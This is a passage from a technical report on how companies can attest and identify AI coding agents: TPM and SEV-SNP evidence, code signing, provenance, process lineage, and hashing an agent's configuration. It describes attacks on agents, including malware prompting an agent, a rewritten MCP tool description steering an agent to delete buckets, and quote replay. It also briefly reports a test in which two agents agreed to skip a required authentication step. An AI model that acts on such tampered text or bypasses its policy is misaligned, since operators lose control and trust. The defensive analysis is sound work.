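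The relying party normally sees only the verifier's verdict, which is reliable only if the verifier made every check. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) found a case where a check was missing. Project Veraison is an open-source verifier and a reference implementation of RATS. Sokolov ran it against a software imitation of a TPM, with four registers that each received one measurement. Three measurements stood for the firmware, boot loader and kernel, and the fourth was a hash of the recorded outcome of an AI agent's tool call.

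Veraison got the basic cases right. It rated an unaltered quote "affirming". When Sokolov put a different outcome into the fourth register, or flipped a single byte of the quote so that the signature no longer matched, the rating was "contraindicated". But Veraison also rated a quote from an earlier session "affirming". It sent out a new nonce for each session, and the TPM included that nonce in the quote, but the part of Veraison that judged these quotes never checked that the nonce in the quote matched the one sent out. Veraison also copied the current session's nonce into its signed result, so anyone reading the result would probably assume that the check had taken place.

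Suppose malware on the employee's laptop saves a good quote on Monday. On Thursday the laptop starts with the altered boot loader, and its register ends at 13. The TPM would report this accurately, but the malware sends Monday's quote instead. A verifier with this gap finds a valid signature and the expected 33, so it approves the laptop. This works until the company changes the reference value or the attestation key.

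Veraison has separate schemes for different kinds of hardware, and Sokolov read the source code of five. The schemes for AMD SEV-SNP and two Arm platforms compared the nonce, but the two TPM schemes did not. Of the TPM schemes, Sokolov tested only `tpm-enacttrust` by running it, so the finding about `parsec-tpm` rests on reading the code.

The repair needs one extra line of code, which passes the nonce from the quote to the stage that applies the operator's policy, and a policy rule that compares it with the session's nonce. With both in place, the same bytes were rated "affirming" in their own session and "contraindicated" in a later one. Sokolov reported the gap on 28 June 2026, and on 10 July a contributor proposed a change that passes the nonce on and adds tests for replay. A maintainer approved the proposal, but it leaves out the policy rule, so an operator would still need to supply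 the comparison. Because the study used an imitation TPM, it is no evidence about the security of real chips. This hardly affects the main finding, since the fault was in the code that checked the quotes and a perfect TPM would not have helped.

### Laptops and confidential virtual machines

A TPM on a laptop records how the machine started, but it doesn't isolate the agent from the other software there. The kernel and an employee with administrator rights can both read and change the agent's memory. Cloud hardware can provide stronger isolation. A cloud server usually runs many customers' virtual machines under a hypervisor, the program that divides the server among them. An ordinary hypervisor can read everything inside each virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are processor features that encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor doesn't have.

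The processor also measures what the virtual machine contains at launch. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how this works on AMD's chips. A small security processor inside the chip takes each page of initial memory in turn and computes:

```
new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, its address,
                     its type, its access permissions)
```

The launch digest comes from the same kind of chain as a PCR value, with more detail at each step. Changing one byte of a memory page changes the final digest, and so does loading the same code at a different address. In a typical launch, the digest covers the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, first small file system, kernel startup options and initial processor state.

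Software inside the virtual machine can then request an attestation report of about one kilobyte. The security processor signs it with a key specific to that chip and its firmware version, and certificates link the key to AMD's root key. The report contains the launch digest and 64 bytes that the requesting software can choose. These bytes can hold a verifier's nonce, which proves the report is fresh. They can also hold the hash of a public key that the virtual machine uses for encrypted connections, so the verifier knows its connection ends inside the machine it has checked.

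The owner can also give AMD's security processor a signed copy of the expected digest before launch. If the actual digest differs, the virtual machine doesn't start. Without this step, a modified machine may run for a while before a verifier detects the change.

According to Asad and colleagues, the same ideas apply to TDX, though the names and the firmware's interface are the main differences. TDX also has registers that software can extend after launch, much like those of a TPM.

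| | Laptop with a TPM | Virtual machine under SEV-SNP or TDX |
|---|---|---|
| What takes the measurements | The startup software, which passes them to the TPM | The chip maker's own firmware |
| What the startup evidence covers | Firmware, boot loader and kernel | The virtual machine's initial memory |
| Which software could tamper with the agent | The kernel and any program with administrator rights | The kernel and privileged programs inside the virtual machine, but not the hypervisor |
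| What else usually runs there | Whatever the employee has installed | Only what the operator put in the image, if the operator is careful |
| Who can physically reach the hardware | The employee, or whoever has the laptop | The cloud company |

The fourth row may offer the biggest gain for attribution. An operator can build a virtual machine that contains one agent and little else, so a verifier can learn much more about the agent from its launch digest than from a laptop's PCRs. But the digest doesn't cover file systems that the virtual machine mounts later or code that it downloads. If the harness is on one of those file systems, two virtual machines with different versions of it can have identical digests. To prevent this, the operator can include a hash of the whole disk in the kernel's startup options, which the digest does cover, and have the kernel check each block against that hash.

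The evidence also covers only the virtual machine. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out that protecting one component of an agent doesn't automatically protect its memory services, tools or links to other agents. If the agent uses an MCP server at another company, a report about the agent's virtual machine doesn't cover that server.

### Four levels of assurance

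Most services will not want to interpret evidence from every make of hardware. *Agent Authenticator* proposes reducing this evidence to four assurance levels (AL). A service could then, for instance, require AL2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes a software package.

| Level | How the agent's key is protected | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In software | A private key in a file |
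| AL1 | In the system's key store without hardware isolation, or by a cloud provider's workload identity alone | A key store that the operating system protects |
| AL2 | In dedicated security hardware, which does not isolate the other software on the machine | A TPM or Apple's Secure Enclave |
| AL3 | In an environment that also isolates the agent's code and measures the program that runs it | SEV-SNP, TDX |

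A laptop would typically reach AL2, and an agent in a confidential virtual machine AL3. The scale mixes the two claims about the device. Levels 0 to 2 depend on where the key is, and only AL3 requires a measurement of running software. The definition of AL2 doesn't mention measured boot, so the employee's laptop could qualify even with the altered boot loader. A service that also needs evidence about startup software would have to request it separately. The paper suggests studying small virtual machines on the laptop, each with its own attestation, to isolate local agents better. The whole scheme is still an unimplemented design.

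### What the verifier has to trust

Anyone relying on these chains has to trust the company at the start of each one. For SEV-SNP, that company is AMD. Asad and colleagues list what this trust assumes, including that AMD built no back door into the chip, keeps its root keys safe and wrote firmware without exploitable flaws. A customer no longer has to trust the cloud company's software or most of its staff, but a failure at AMD would undermine every SEV-SNP report. Likewise, TPM attestation depends on the manufacturer that certifies the endorsement keys, and Apple's attestation depends on Apple.

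Using only software, researchers chained several firmware flaws in AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors to extract the secret from which a chip derives its signing keys. An attacker with that secret can forge attestation reports for any firmware version on that chip, including versions without the flaws. AMD has patched the flaw that gave the researchers initial access.

Other attacks need physical access. Researchers have broken the protection of current cloud processors by placing hardware between the processor and its memory, an attack that AMD treats as outside the scope of the design. Excluding physical attacks may be acceptable in a guarded data centre, but it is harder to justify for a laptop, since the person who might want to falsify the evidence may well be the laptop's user.

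The code that takes the first measurement is another weak point, because nothing has measured it. An attacker who replaced this code could make it report 41, 27 and 68 every time, regardless of what started. Chip makers therefore build this code into the hardware, or have the hardware check a signature on it before it runs.

The verifier can also be flawed, as Veraison's missing comparison shows. For SEV-SNP, Asad and colleagues recommend that the verifier keep its own copy of AMD's root key instead of downloading one for each check, because a network attacker could substitute a false key during the download. It should also reject revoked certificates and old firmware, and compare the 64 chosen bytes with what it expects. Even then, the verdict is only as reliable as the reference values, since an approved image with a back door in it will still match them.

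### What if the signature algorithm fails?

All of this evidence depends on nobody being able to forge a signature without the private key. AMD's reports use ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves, and TPMs commonly use ECDSA or the older RSA method. If someone found a serious enough weakness in the mathematics, they could calculate the private key from the public one without extracting it from the chip.

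This possibility became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and didn't mention security hardware, so the announcement isn't evidence that anyone can forge a TPM quote or an AMD report, but it doesn't rule this out. They exempted only the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers and don't include ECDSA or RSA. Measurements look safer than signatures, because one of the exempt standards is built from widely used hash functions such as SHA-256.

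The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and US officials have expressed a similar view. The officials did not describe current encryption as broken, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

For device attestation, the concern is mainly how long a replacement would take. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027. A company can also update its servers and verifier, but parts of a laptop's attestation may be fixed during chip manufacturing. If the TPM supports a newer algorithm, the company can create a new attestation key in minutes. If it doesn't, or if the hardware checks the first firmware with a key that no update can change, the company may have to replace the laptop. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned of this problem, according to *Push to Transition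 to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026). The agency advises operators of national security systems to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, and to plan for replacing equipment where necessary. Otto reports that new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

Choosing a replacement is somewhat complicated. Two of the new standards, one of them for signatures, rely on lattice problems, and Anthropic published separate research in the same week that weakened the case for both. Anthropic found no practical break but said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. For firmware, NSA slides recommend LMS and XMSS, two older signature methods that depend only on hash functions. These suit a manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year better than they suit a laptop's attestation key, because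 the signer must track which one-time keys it has used, and reusing one can allow forgeries.

An investigator in 2031 may need to rely on a session record that a laptop signed in 2026. If attackers can forge that kind of signature by then, the signature alone will no longer distinguish the original from a later fake. The company can reduce this risk by giving an outside party a hash of each record when the laptop signs it, provided that party protects its own log with a signature method that remains secure.

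## How is the running program identified?

Because the startup measurements end with the kernel, identifying the program that deleted the bucket takes separate evidence. That evidence can answer three questions:

- Which bytes are these? A hash identifies one exact version of a file.
- Who published them? A code signature links the file to the holder of a signing key, usually a company.
- How were they built? Build provenance links the file to its source code and to the system that compiled or packaged it.

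A list of known program hashes needs a new entry for every release, as do the reference values for startup software. The publisher's name usually stays the same between releases, but a signature covers whatever the key holder signed, including a version that an intruder inserted into the build. The file's name is no evidence, since anyone can name a script `coding-agent`.

### What macOS, Windows and Linux check

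The developer of a Mac program signs a list of hashes called the code directory. According to Apple's *TN3126*, the list has one hash for each page of the program (4,096 bytes in Apple's example), plus hashes of other items such as the privileges the program requests. A hash of the whole list, the cdhash, identifies the code exactly. A program built for both Intel and Apple processors contains two versions with different cdhashes, so a company with both kinds of Mac needs two reference values for one release.

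The page hashes let the kernel check a large program piece by piece as it loads. macOS doesn't always do this, but it does by default for programs that use the hardened runtime, a set of stricter protections that the developer can switch on.

Developers who distribute outside the App Store sign with a Developer ID certificate from Apple. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, a valid signature proves that nobody has tampered with the software since the developer signed it. Notarization is a separate step, and it means that Apple received a copy of the software and found no known malware in it. Anyone in the distribution chain can request notarization, so it isn't evidence of who wrote the program. Macs with Apple processors won't run native code without a signature, but an "ad hoc" signature, which identifies nobody, is enough.

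When someone first opens downloaded software, macOS's Gatekeeper checks that it comes from an identified developer, is notarized and hasn't been altered. Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS* also says that users can override Gatekeeper unless device management prevents it. Command-line tools such as `curl` and `npm` generally don't mark the files they fetch as downloads, so an agent installed with them may be checked only for known malware.

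The Windows equivalent is Authenticode. It hashes the program file, except for the few fields that signing changes, and stores the publisher's signature and certificate in the file or in a separate catalogue. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Code Signing* obliges issuers of publicly trusted certificates to verify the applicant's identity. Windows normally runs unsigned programs too, though it may show a warning first if they came from the internet. A company can use application control to allow only programs from certain publishers or with certain hashes.

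Linux distributions usually check signatures when they install a package, and not when a program starts. The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can fill this gap. It hashes files as programs load them, adds each hash to a list and extends a TPM register with it, so a TPM quote can cover the list just as it covers the boot log. IMA can also appraise a file, which means comparing it with a stored hash or signature and refusing access if they don't match. A policy determines which files it measures. The default policy in the Linux kernel documentation (2008) includes these rules:

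```
measure func=BPRM_CHECK                       programs being started
measure func=FILE_MMAP mask=MAY_EXEC          files loaded into memory as code
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ uid=0   files that root opens to read
```

An administrator usually has to switch this policy on. Even then, IMA normally measures a file once, and again only if the file changes, and its list doesn't show which process used the file. The list could prove that a particular version of the agent had run since the laptop started, but not that it ran in the session that deleted the bucket.

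| | What it identifies | When the check happens | What still runs by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS code signing | The developer and the exact code | At first opening, then often page by page as code loads | Software for which the user overrides the warning |
| Windows Authenticode | The publisher | When Windows, a security product or a company policy asks for it | Most unsigned programs |
| Linux IMA | The exact file | Before the file runs or loads as code | Everything, if the policy only measures |

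### How was the program built?

An attacker who gets into a publisher's signing system can obtain a genuine signature on a malicious program. *Diverify* (Okafor, Kuppusamy and colleagues, 2024) cites a North Korean group that did this with an application from the software company CyberLink, so the malicious program carried a valid signature naming CyberLink.

The recipient can also check build provenance, a signed statement that links an artefact, such as a package or a program file, to its source and the system that built it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what such a statement should contain and how far to trust it. Its first build level requires only that the statement exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps.

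Sigstore is a set of tools for signing such statements without a long-lived key that someone could steal. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes the process for GitHub Actions, a service that builds software automatically:

1. The build job obtains a signed token from GitHub that identifies it.
2. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a new signing key to that job. The certificate is valid for only a few minutes.
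3. The job signs the artefact and its provenance.
4. Rekor, a log to which entries can be added but not removed, records the signature, certificate and provenance.
5. The job discards the private key.

For a coding agent's package, a simplified statement might look like this:

```json
{
  "artefact": "coding-agent-2.4.1.tgz",
  "sha256": "9c1f...",
  "repository": "github.com/example/coding-agent",
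  "commit": "4be7...",
  "workflow": "release.yml"
}
```

The company hashes the package it downloaded and compares the result with `9c1f...`. It then checks the signature and the log entry, and compares the repository and workflow with those it expects. Without that last comparison, the check offers little protection, because an attacker can build a package from a different repository and get valid provenance for it.

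The statement can still be false or misleading. Okafor and colleagues describe three ways an attacker could get a valid signature that the developer never intended: stealing the developer's account, compromising the identity provider or tampering with the signing tool. They propose requiring proofs from several independent sources and signing inside protected hardware, which took under 100 milliseconds in a typical deployment of their prototype. Even these measures wouldn't reveal malicious code that a trusted developer deliberately put in the repository.

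Reproducible builds reduce the need to trust the build system. A build is reproducible if anyone who follows the same instructions with the same source and tools gets identical bytes. Suppose three organisations rebuild version 2.4.1 and all get `9c1f...`, while the package on the download site has the hash `77ab...`. Something other than the published source probably went into that package, even if its provenance looks correct. To make a build reproducible, the publisher has to remove accidental differences such as timestamps and file order, and record the exact compiler version. Outsiders can't do this comparison if the agent's source is closed.

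### Provenance for agent cards and packages

Red Hat's August 2026 work applies Sigstore to an agent card, the public statement of what an agent can do. Rossoctl, a program that manages agents on server clusters, already checked that a card belonged to the workload presenting it. But someone who broke into the card's storage could substitute another card, and the workload would still pass that check. Rossoctl can now also check that the card came from the expected repository and workflow.

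This provenance covers the agent's description, and the program itself could still be different. Rossoctl can reject a card whose signature fails, but during the transition to signing it accepts a card with no Sigstore signature, even when enforcement is on. An attacker who can replace a stored card could therefore leave the signature out, although the card's status would then show that it had no provenance. Red Hat also points to an experimental feature of SPIRE, the software that issues identities to these workloads, which comes closer to identifying the program. With this feature, SPIRE refuses an identity to any workload whose container image (the packaged program and its files) is unsigned.

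Packages also pass through a registry on their way to a laptop. In a dependency confusion attack, an outsider publishes a package on a public registry with the same name as a company's private package and a higher version number, so the company's installer picks the outsider's package. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, points out that Sigstore signatures don't show which registry delivered a package, because a file has the same signature whichever registry it comes from.

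McCann proposes that registries countersign packages. The publisher signs first, then the registry checks that signature and the publisher's right to use the name, and adds its own signature. The company's installer stores a fingerprint of the registry's key for each group of package names, and rejects a package from that group if another registry signed it. In an implementation for McCann's own company, verification typically took one to two milliseconds. But the fingerprints are in the same project file as the registry settings, so an attacker who can edit the file may be able to change both. McCann recommends keeping the fingerprints in a separate, protected file.

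None of the eight package systems that McCann compares requires all of these steps. NuGet, the system for Microsoft's .NET, comes closest, but its countersignatures are optional and the installer doesn't enforce them by default. The public npm registry, the main source of JavaScript packages, signs packages, and the command `npm audit signatures` checks the signatures. The comparison incorrectly lists npm as having no registry signature.

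### The interpreter problem

Many agents are JavaScript or Python files that a general-purpose runtime executes. When the employee starts one of these with `node cli.js`, the operating system starts Node.js, which then opens `cli.js`. The operating system treats this as a program opening a data file. The signature on Node.js is genuine whether Node.js is running the agent, a backup script or malware.

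In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compared Claude Code with a short Python agent of their own on the same Windows workstation. Claude Code left all six kinds of evidence they looked for, including an identifiable program file, an installed editor extension and a history folder. The Python agent left only two, a connection to the model provider and a shell that `python.exe` had started. Its program file was the Python interpreter, which did not identify the agent.

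The problem also affects any service that uses the requesting program's signature to decide what to release. *Delegated authority, running locally* (Culea, 2026) proposes such a check for 1Password. If the check accepted the signature on Node.js as proof of the agent, every Node.js script on the laptop would pass.

To identify the agent, the company has to measure every file that can supply code or decide which code loads. For a Node.js agent on Linux, these include:

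| What Node.js loads | Example | Does the signature on Node.js cover it? | Does IMA's default policy measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runtime itself | `node` | Yes | Yes |
| Shared libraries and compiled add-ons | `search.node` | No | Yes |
| The agent's main script | `cli.js` | No | Only if the employee runs it directly |
| Imported packages | `node_modules/http-client/index.js` | No | No |
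| Files that determine which code to import | `package.json` | No | No |
| A script that an environment variable tells Node.js to load first | `NODE_OPTIONS="--require ./setup.js"` | No | No |
| Code in the command itself | `node -e "..."` | No | No, as there is no file |

Whether IMA measures the main script depends on how the script starts. If the employee runs `./cli.js`, the kernel opens the script to find out which interpreter it needs, and IMA measures both the script and the interpreter. If the employee runs `node cli.js`, the kernel starts only Node.js, which then reads the script. IMA doesn't measure the script in this case, because the policy's rule about reading covers only root and the employee is an ordinary user. Agents installed through npm usually start the first way, so IMA measures their main script but not the packages it imports, which only Node.js reads. Someone could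 alter one of those packages so that the agent deletes buckets, without changing any measurement in the list.

An administrator could add a rule that makes IMA measure every file UID 1000 reads. This would cover the imported packages, along with every document, photo and cached web page that the employee's programs open.

Newer Linux kernels offer a more selective method, in which an interpreter checks with the kernel whether a file is allowed to run as a program before running it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* page recommends this check for every file that the interpreter treats as code, including libraries. A patch by Zohar (2024), *ima: instantiate the bprm_creds_for_exec() hook*, makes IMA measure the file during the check. But the interpreter must be written to make the check, and it can ignore a refusal. Under the kernel's default settings, interpreters are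 expected to run files even if the check fails. Berger (2024), replying to an earlier version of the patch, noted that enforcing the result would break existing scripts, because `python foo.py` currently works even if the file lacks execute permission.

Publishers can avoid much of the problem by packing the runtime and the agent's scripts into one executable, so that one signature covers both. Similarly, the signature of a Mac app bundle, a folder that macOS treats as one program, includes a hash of every script inside, so verifying the whole bundle will detect a changed script. The kernel's page checks won't detect it, because they cover executable code and Node.js reads scripts as data. A script outside a bundle can have its own signature, but macOS stores it in the file's extended attributes, which many transfer methods drop.

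Even when the agent is a single signed executable, the signature doesn't cover the plugins and MCP servers that the employee adds later. A company needs to measure these too, and it can combine the measurements into one hash over all the agent's dependencies.

### Changes after launch

Even if monitoring software measured all the right files when the employee started the agent at 17:30, the program that deleted the bucket at 02:14 may have been different.

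Some agents update themselves in the background. If an updater installs version 2.4.2 at 23:00, the files on disk change while the running process still has version 2.4.1 in memory. An investigator who hashes the files the next morning identifies the wrong version. The process may also run code from both versions, because a Node.js program can load a module when it is first needed, and a module that the session first uses at 01:00 may come from the new release.

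The same problem arises without an update when an agent loads a plugin hours into a session. The solution in both cases is to measure each file when the program opens it and add the result to the session's record. The measurement has to come from the opened file, not its path, because otherwise someone could swap the file between the check and the read. The Linux kernel documentation warns about this risk.

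Changes in memory are harder to detect because they may leave every file intact. Another program with enough rights can attach to the agent as a debugger and alter its instructions. Node.js has a built-in debugger, and another process run by the same user can normally switch it on while the agent is running and use it to run any JavaScript inside the agent. The page hashes on a Mac offer little protection here because they cover only code from the signed file. Node.js translates JavaScript into machine code in memory while the program runs, so no publisher can sign that code in advance.

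### Who started the program?

An unaltered agent can also act for the wrong caller. Any program in the employee's account can usually start the agent and give it a prompt, as malware in compromised Nx packages did in August 2025. The agent's hash, signature and provenance would all be correct. Process ancestry, or lineage, can reveal the difference:

```
Started by the employee:
terminal > shell > agent > shell > cloud command-line program

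Started by malware:
terminal > shell > npm install > install script > agent > shell > cloud command-line program
```

The last three programs are the same in both chains, so an investigator who stops at the agent would blame the same program in both cases. The investigator has to look further up the chain to find the install script.

A chain of names and process IDs is weak evidence because malware can use any name. For each process, macOS can also give monitoring software the fields in Apple's *es_process_t*, including the cdhash, the developer's team identifier, the parent process and the "responsible" process. When the program is an interpreter, monitoring software also needs to record the script it is running. North Pole Security's *macOS Telemetry Schema* has separate fields for the parent, the program and the script, so an entry can show that Node.js was running `cli.js`.

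The responsible process is the one whose permissions macOS checks when a program tries to do something sensitive, such as record the screen. In *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple support engineer called Quinn explains that macOS generally finds the responsible process by following the chain from child to parent, but that a program can break the chain and macOS doesn't always follow it as expected. *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process* describes how Qt Creator, a tool for writing software, became responsible for every application that developers launched from it. In both chains above, the responsible process would probably be the terminal, so that field alone wouldn't distinguish the employee from the malware. The company therefore needs to keep every parent in between as well.

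Lineage only covers work that starts a new process. If the harness itself sends the deletion request to the cloud provider, the chain ends at the harness and doesn't record the request. Similarly, an agent that runs permanently in the background may take instructions from several programs, none of which started it.

It is also hard to recognise an unknown agent from its lineage. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but differ in identity, for instance because one connects to a language model and the other to an ordinary web service. If *β* stands for everything observable about a program's behaviour, and *f* is a detector that uses only *β*, then for twins *a* and *b*:

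```
β(a) = β(b),  so  f(a) = f(b)
```

If a harmless program looks the same as an agent to a detector, the detector must either flag this harmless twin or miss the agent. Canale and Soulis tested this with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, each run five times on one workstation. Two simple rules based on process trees and connections flagged every harmless twin. Their own detector, which also checks which service the program connects to, flagged none of the twins and detected every agent in most runs. The test was small, and a detector that also used the timing and volume of traffic might separate some real agents from ordinary scripts.

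Timing also limited the detector. It often relied on the laptop's temporary record of recently used internet names, which kept the provider's name for only one to five minutes. An agent that was active intermittently showed up in about one scan in three. Monitoring that records every process and connection as it starts would catch more of these agents, but it would also collect far more data about everything else the employee runs.

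## How are an agent's configuration and dependencies measured?

Two laptops can run the same agent program, yet their agents can behave very differently because they are configured differently. Suppose the employee's harness has only its built-in tools and must ask before every shell command. A colleague has the same release but has turned off the approval prompts, connected an MCP server that reports unused cloud storage, and added a project instruction to clean up without asking. Every program hash and signature matches, but if both people go home at 17:30, the employee's agent will wait until morning for approval, while the colleague's can delete a bucket at 02:14.

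*AI Identity* separates three levels: the model is the trained weights, the agent is a deployment of the model with particular instructions and tools, and the workload is one execution of that agent. An attacker can inject instructions or abuse a tool without changing the weights. The active configuration describes the agent level for one session.

### What the active configuration includes

| Item | What to record | How it could matter to the bucket |
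|---|---|---|
| Model | The name and version the harness requests | A weaker model may misjudge which data is old |
| Instructions | The system prompt, and the company's and project's instruction files | One of them may tell the agent to clean up |
| Permission mode | Which actions need approval | It decides whether the agent had to wait |
| Skills | Folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for particular tasks | A clean-up skill may contain a deletion script |
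| MCP servers and their tools | Each tool's name, description and parameters | The model may act on what a tool's description suggests |
| Environment variables | Those that affect the harness or its tools | One may select the live cloud account instead of the test account |
| Network access | The services the sandbox lets the agent reach | It decides whether the request could leave the laptop |

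An agent's model reads tool descriptions when it decides what to do. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that names, descriptions and parameter formats directly affect an agent's planning, so a list of installed packages is not enough to measure its configuration. Suppose the MCP server's `find_unused` tool has the description "Lists buckets that nobody has read for 90 days". If someone changes this to "Lists buckets that are safe to delete", the tool's code and output stay the same, but an agent told to tidy up old test data may now delete everything on the list.

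The files on disk can also include many that the session never used. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes recording, for each run, which skills were available to the model, which it activated and which the harness excluded. For example, a laptop might have 40 skills installed, of which the harness offers 12 to the model and the model loads two. A deletion script in one of the 28 skills that weren't offered is unlikely to have deleted the bucket.

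### From several settings files to one configuration

Most of these values can come from more than one place. Claude Code has five levels of settings, according to Anthropic's documentation. From highest priority to lowest, they are:

1. Managed settings, which the organisation deploys.
2. Settings that the user passes on the command line for one session.
3. Project local settings, which are the user's own for one project.
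4. Shared project settings, which the team stores with the code.
5. User settings, which are the user's own for every project.

If several levels define the same setting, Claude Code normally uses the value from the highest level. But it combines most lists, including the list of commands the agent may run without asking. Environment variables each have their own rule instead of following this order. `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` overrides the model in any settings file, whereas `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_MODEL` applies only if no settings file specifies a model.

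For the employee's session, the settings might combine like this:

| Source | Model | Commands allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|
| User settings | A | `git status` |
| Shared project settings | B | `npm test` |
| Project local settings | | Cloud storage commands |
| `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` | C | |
| **In force** | **C** | **All three** |

No single source contains the configuration in force. The employee may not remember adding the rule about cloud storage, because Claude Code writes such a rule when someone answers a permission request with "Yes, and don't ask again".

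The same settings files can have different effects in different versions of a program, so hashing them all would not be enough to identify an agent's configuration. Before version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, any settings file could switch on its `bypassPermissions` mode, but newer versions ignore that setting in project files. Two employees with identical files can therefore have different permission modes if one of them has not updated the program.

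The configuration that applies can also depend on where the session starts. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, its coding agent Codex gives priority to the project configuration file closest to the working directory. Codex ignores that project's settings if the user has marked the project as untrusted. OpenAI's *Config basics* adds that an organisation can forbid particular values, such as never asking for approval.

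To find the configuration in force, a company can have its own software read every source and apply the harness's rules, but the company then has to keep up with changes to those rules. Alternatively, the harness can export the values it is using, which is easier but lets an altered harness report false ones. The company can reduce both problems by starting the harness from its own launcher, which sets the most important values through managed settings and removes unexpected environment variables.

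The record should also include the source of each value, so that a reviewer can tell whether the company or the employee allowed the cloud storage commands. Claude Code's `/status` command lists the loaded settings files, but not which file supplied each value.

The model should have no part in the measurement. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes a test in which two agents agreed to skip part of an authentication step that their policy required. The researchers who ran the test thought the models had treated the policy as negotiable.

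### Computing the root hash

The configuration refers to other things, which may refer to more. The session uses an MCP server, the server offers tools, and a skill may call a script that needs a package. These items and the links between them form a dependency graph, which the company can reduce to a single root hash:

1. List every item, and which other items it depends on.
2. Write each item in a canonical form, so that the same content always gives the same bytes.
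3. Hash those bytes to get the item's content hash.
4. Starting with the items that depend on nothing, compute a hash for each item *v*:

```
h(v) = H(type || content hash || sorted hashes of v's dependencies)
```

The last item is the session's own settings. Its hash is the root hash, which depends on every other hash in the graph, so changing any item changes the root hash.

The canonical form is necessary because two files with different bytes can mean the same thing. In JSON, a common format for settings, `{"mode":"ask","network":false}` means the same with its two entries swapped or with extra spaces. The RFC 8785 standard fixes the order of entries, the spacing and the number format. Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan*, a guide to agent-management software, describes applying it to MCP server manifests before checking their signatures. For instructions, it is safer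 to hash the exact text the model receives.

A path such as `/home/employee/project` would give every employee a different root hash, so the measuring program can replace the home directory with a placeholder. It should leave passwords out, because anyone with the hash of a weak password can find the password by guessing. It can instead record that the variable was set.

Including the type in the formula prevents a skill and a tool description with the same text from having the same hash. Sorting gives two laptops the same root if they load the same plugins in a different order. But because sorting discards the original order, a main model and a fallback model can be swapped without changing the root. Where order or role matters, the parent item's content has to include it.

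The formula doesn't work if dependencies form a loop. Suppose a skill called `deploy` calls `rollback` when something fails, and `rollback` calls `deploy` to reinstall the previous version. Computing either hash would require the other. The usual solution is to treat each group of items that can all reach one another as one item. Its content is a list of the members, with their names, types and content hashes, and the links between members. Its dependencies are whatever the members use outside the group. A change to `rollback` then also changes the hash that stands for `deploy`, as it should, because `deploy` can run `rollback`.

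### A worked example

This example uses the same toy hash as the boot example, the remainder after division by 97. Each type has a two-digit code. The last column shows the hashes after someone rewrites the description of `find_unused`, which changes its content hash from 52 to 59.

| Item | Type | Content hash | Depends on | Hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool `list_buckets` | 11 | 35 | | 68 | 68 |
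| Tool `find_unused` | 11 | 52 | | 85 | **92** |
| MCP server | 12 | 40 | Both tools | 03 | **10** |
| Project instructions | 13 | 27 | | 66 | 66 |
| Model name | 14 | 81 | | 26 | 26 |
| Session settings (root) | 15 | 60 | Server, instructions, model | 96 | **62** |

For the MCP server, the calculation joins 12, 40, 68 and 85 to make 12406885, which leaves a remainder of 3. After the change, 92 replaces 85 and the remainder is 10. The root changes from 1560032666 to 1560102666, and its remainder changes from 96 to 62.

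As with the boot log, an investigator needs the individual hashes to find out what changed. If the company has kept them, the investigator can follow the differences from the root to the server and then to `find_unused`. To read the old description, they also need a saved copy of the text. The hash cannot show whether the change mattered, since correcting a spelling mistake would also have changed the root.

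### Finding the links

The root hash covers only what is in the graph. Many tools can list an agent's components in a bill of materials, but they often leave out the links between them. *AgentFlow* (2026) compared several of these tools. One found 971 components, including agents, models and prompts, but no links. Another found 141 components and 22 links, mostly between agents and models. A more detailed format in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) records each skill's content hash, declared permissions and dependencies.

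A skill's dependencies are hard to measure because an instruction in ordinary language, such as one to install a package or use another skill, can create a dependency. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) looks for such dependencies in the text and finds that skills reusing other skills can bring in packages that a package list doesn't show.

Analysing an agent's source code finds only part of the graph too. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) analysed 67 agent repositories and found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations, such as running a command or using the network. It could trace a possible input source for 41% of them. Some of the rest may have no such source, so the analysis did not necessarily miss 59% of the links. Plugins and remote tools that an agent adds while it runs are also absent from its source code. For a session record, a log of what the harness loaded is therefore better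 evidence than a graph from source code alone.

### Proving one item

Sometimes the company needs to prove one fact about the configuration to an outsider, such as that the agent had a certain network rule, without revealing the agent's instructions or tools. If the configuration has 512 items directly under one root, the formula above requires the outsider to have the other 511 hashes, which total 16,352 bytes with SHA-256.

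A binary hash tree makes the proof much smaller. It hashes the 512 items, called leaves, in pairs to get 256 values, then pairs those to get 128, and continues until one value is left. This takes nine rounds, because 2⁹ = 512. To check one leaf, the outsider combines it with its neighbour's hash, combines the result with the hash of the neighbouring pair, and repeats this up to the root. The proof needs one hash per round:

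```
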